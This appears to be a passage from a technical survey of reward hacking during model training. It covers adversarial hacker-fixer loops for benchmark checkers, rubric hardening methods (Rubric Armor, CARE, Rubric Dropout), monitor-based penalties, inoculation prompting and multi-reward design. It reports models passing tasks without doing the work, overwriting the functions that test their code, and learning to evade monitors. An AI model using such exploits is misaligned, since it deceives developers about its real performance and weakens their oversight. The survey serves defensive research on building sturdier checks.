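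Each counterexample rules out at least the program that failed, so a search through N candidates ends within N rounds. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that the loop may never end if there are infinitely many candidates, and that even a finite search can be too slow. Speed depends on how many programs each counterexample rules out. The first counterexample above eliminates every program that doesn't return 1 for the inputs 0 and 1. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (2021) describes a case where each counterexample eliminates only the program that produced it, so the search continues until the synthesizer happens to guess the answer.

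These guarantees no longer hold if a fallible judge replaces the checker. If the judge misses a failure, the loop ends with a wrong program. If it reports that the larger of 1 and 1 should be 2, that false example rules out every correct program, and the loop can never succeed. Rubrics have no formal specification behind them, so the judge also has to decide what counts as a failure, and each decision changes the specification.

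### Attacking the checker before training

Developers can run a similar loop on a checker by searching for wrong answers that it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested deliberately faulty checkers and stricter versions of them on the same generated answers. One mathematics checker, which accepted any answer whose first number was right, passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%. Rejecting answers that contradicted themselves made no further difference, but comparing the numbers more precisely removed the remaining errors.

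Such faults are easy to find. A search that chose from a fixed pool of answer templates, using only the rewards as feedback, found an exploit of the faulty mathematics checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials and within four queries in all 100.

The same paper compared two open-source mathematics checkers on 100 answers, 60 of them wrong. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but the first also accepted 10 of the wrong ones, while the stricter checker accepted none. However, the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the other, so it might reject correct answers written in a format it can't read.

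*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates both the attacks on task checkers and the repairs. The researchers first told frontier models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without showing them the checkers' code. On 323 tasks (16%), at least one model passed without doing the work. Their loop uses three language-model agents: a hacker that tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer that changes the checker to block the exploit, and a solver that attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a repair only if the honest solution still passes.

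The hacker could read the checker's code, even though the agents the researchers wanted to defend against could not. This let a weak hacker find exploits that a stronger one might miss. On one task, hackers with access to the code twice found an exploit that hackers without it had not found in 49 attempts.

The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired checkers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

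| Attacks | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the model's own exploits | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, the model's own exploits | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench tasks involve writing fast code for graphics chips and all share one checker, so a repair found on one task protects the others. Terminal Bench tasks are much more varied, and some could not be repaired by any checker. For example, one requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

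The repairs also blocked honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by testing repairs against one stored solution instead of using a solver. The final checker then rejected every honest solution the models wrote, because the repairs had blocked a standard function that the stored solution didn't use. Relaxing those repairs restored Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate to 98% while all the test attacks still failed. But when the researchers relaxed an earlier version from the loop in the same way, 61% of the model's own attacks succeeded.

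In this loop, the fixer decides whether a success was honest. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives that decision to a separate judge, so that the fixer doesn't receive honest solutions as exploits. AI developers have begun to use such loops in training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes an attacking agent that found many exploits the model's developers hadn't seen during training. The developers repaired the environments and reran the agent until it found no more.

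A better attacker might still succeed, and repairs can be too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) optimized against simulated social rules on subjects such as drug patents and credit cards, and patched loopholes as they appeared. New loopholes accumulated through all 100 rounds. Many patches fixed the wording of a rule but left the underlying exploit in place.

### Repairing a rubric before training

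*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third agent then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. It runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three in a row without an accepted revision.

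The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, each pair with one answer known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed answer.

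They then trained three models with rubrics from each method, and RubricArmor's gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though often by a small margin. On one test that corrects for length, a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 24.3% with RubricArmor's rubrics and 22.8% with the best competing rubrics. The experiment didn't track a proxy score and a reference score through training, so it is only indirect evidence that the rubrics resist exploitation.

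Revising a rubric takes many calls to a language model, mostly in the first three rounds, but it is done only once. By default, a single model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so all four roles could miss the same flaw. The judge's mistakes can also end up in the rubric.

### Revising a rubric during training

A repair made before training can't address exploits that emerge later. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubrics as the policy changes. GPT-4.1 first writes a good reference answer to every prompt. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any later answer that breaks the prohibition earns zero. Otherwise, the judge looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and sharpens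 the rubric accordingly.

In one case, a user asked for the script of a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code. After comparing the code with the reference answer, the judge added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its win rate, or how often its answers beat reference answers. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%. In three repeat runs with CARE, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300.

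These runs don't show whether revision would keep working for much longer. Training returned to each prompt about once every 94 steps, and a revised rubric took effect on the next visit, so the 300 steps tested only about two rounds of revision per prompt.

CARE also shows that revising a rubric with an unreliable judge can be worse than leaving it alone. Two stronger models reviewed the judge's decisions about exploits, and both agreed with 95.2% of those made with reference answers but 65.3% of those made without them. A separate experiment tested repairing exploits without the sharpening step. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, fixed rubrics gave a score of 81.2. Repairs with reference answers raised it to 82.9, while repairs without them lowered it to 77.4.

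CARE raised the time per training step by 41%, from 318 to 449 seconds, not counting the one-time work of writing the reference answers.

### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a way to vary the scoring criteria during training that takes less computation. At each training step, their method ignores a random share of the criteria in each rubric. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. It requires no extra calls to the judge.

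On average, the method favours the same answers as the full rubric. What it adds is noise, and it adds most to answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads the others by four points because it meets one four-point criterion, while another leads by four points because it meets four one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the variance of an answer's lead is

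0.5 · 0.5 · (sum of the squared weights).

This is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A stock phrase that satisfies one valuable criterion therefore earns a less consistent reward than an answer that is better in many ways. The researchers treat this as a motivation for the method because they haven't shown that it explains the results.

They trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and took the reference scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

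| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, and it reduced the later decline without preventing it. Without dropout, the reference score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

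Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes both copies half the time and gave better reference scores for every model size on both subjects.

### Penalizing exploits or removing them

Developers can leave the specification unchanged and add a monitor that looks for exploits. They can penalize the answers it flags or exclude them from training.

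Researchers compared these options while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. The model could overwrite the function that tested its code. Without intervention, it did this on 79% of new attempts to pass without solving the problem. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced this rate to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Imperfect monitors also helped, and penalties generally protected better than screening. But penalties slowed learning slightly more, because they sometimes fell on honest solutions.

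A small penalty can fail even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose a successful answer earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits and the penalty only removes their reward, an exploit still earns 0.1 on average, which is more than an honest failure earns. For honest failure to score higher on problems the model can't solve, a caught exploit must earn less than −1/9.

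*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) warns that a monitor can suppress exploits, but the model may also learn to evade it. In the paper's three environments, easier problems reduced exploitation with or without a monitor. This fits the earlier argument that exploits matter most when honest success is rare.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, is to ask for the exploit during training and remove the request afterwards, in the hope that the model will cheat only when asked. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole almost every time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the request. The technique was less reliable for the Qwen model that overwrote its tests. Some runs ended with little cheating, but in others the model learned the exploit almost completely.

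Developers can also remove the exploits they know about, although they will probably remove the easy ones first. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit to test whether removing easy exploits but leaving difficult ones would stop a model from learning to cheat. They haven't yet answered the question, because their Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for exploits.

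How much it helps to remove easy exploits may depend on the model. In a related experiment, EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Without instructions to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new problems and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. Removing easy exploits should help more with a model like GPT-OSS, because learning them would otherwise lead it to use exploits it hasn't seen.

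### When several checks are better than one

Suppose two checkers each pass 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent and an answer must pass both, only 1% of wrong answers get through. But if 5% of wrong answers pass both because of a shared weakness, adding more checkers with that weakness can't bring the rate below 5%. An optimizer will also tend to move towards wrong answers that pass every checker, as happened with ensembles of reward models.

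A combination therefore works best when its parts fail in different ways, as the known directions and the renaming check did in the train puzzles. The hybrid mathematics checker that Huang and colleagues tested was easier to fool because an answer had to pass only one of its two parts.

Adding scores together creates another problem, because a high score on an easy component can make up for a low score on a hard one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Both rewards are reasonable, and short correct solutions exist. But suppose a careful solution is correct 30% of the time and always too long, while a guess is always short and never correct. The careful solution then earns 0.3 on average, less than the 1 earned by the guess.

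The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved a problem at least once in four attempts, and the average length of its answers.

| Reward | Problems solved | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21% | 9 |
| Reward only if correct and brief | 22% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58% | 175 |

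Reducing the weight on brevity didn't help, because this kind of training compares the answers within a group and rescales their rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and four are short. With a 10% weight on brevity, the short ones earn 0.1 and the others 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so after rescaling the short answers score +1 and the long ones −1. A 50% weight gives the same result. On problems the model can't solve, the whole training signal therefore comes from brevity, however small its weight.

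Requiring both properties also failed. Only short correct answers earned anything, and the model ended up guessing. The successful rule made brevity a bonus for correct answers:

reward = C · (1 + B) / 2,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and B is 1 if it is brief, and each is otherwise 0. A wrong answer earns nothing however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. CARE's prohibitions work in a similar way, since a high score on other criteria can't make up for breaking one.

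This rule needs one component that developers can trust. Li, Woo and colleagues chose it by briefly training the model on each reward alone and picking the reward that moved the model least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. In their experiments this method always picked correctness, but they warn that a reward can move the model only slightly and still be a poor guide to the intended goal.

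### Stricter checks and fewer successes

Adding requirements also makes answers less likely to pass, even when they are correct. If five checkers each accept 95% of correct answers and err independently, only 77% of correct answers pass all five.

A stricter specification can leave a model with fewer successes to learn from. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If 2% of its attempts pass, about 15% of the problems have at least one success. If a stricter specification reduces the pass rate to 0.3%, only 2.4% of them do, and the rest provide no training signal. Tan suspected a similar shortage of successes on the filtered Dafny tasks.

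*Multi-Reward Hacking* describes an experiment that combined a reward for correctness with a reward for giving a negative number as the final answer, though the correct answer was negative on only about 5% of the problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 39% of problems when it was rewarded only for answers that were both correct and negative, compared with 48% when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

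Partial credit gives the model more to learn from, but it can reward answers that never meet the full requirement. Tightening the specification gradually may be safer. During training with CARE, rewards dipped around steps 100 and 200, as the policy encountered stricter versions of the rubrics, and then recovered. Starting with easier problems could give the model more honest successes under a strict checker and make exploits less attractive.
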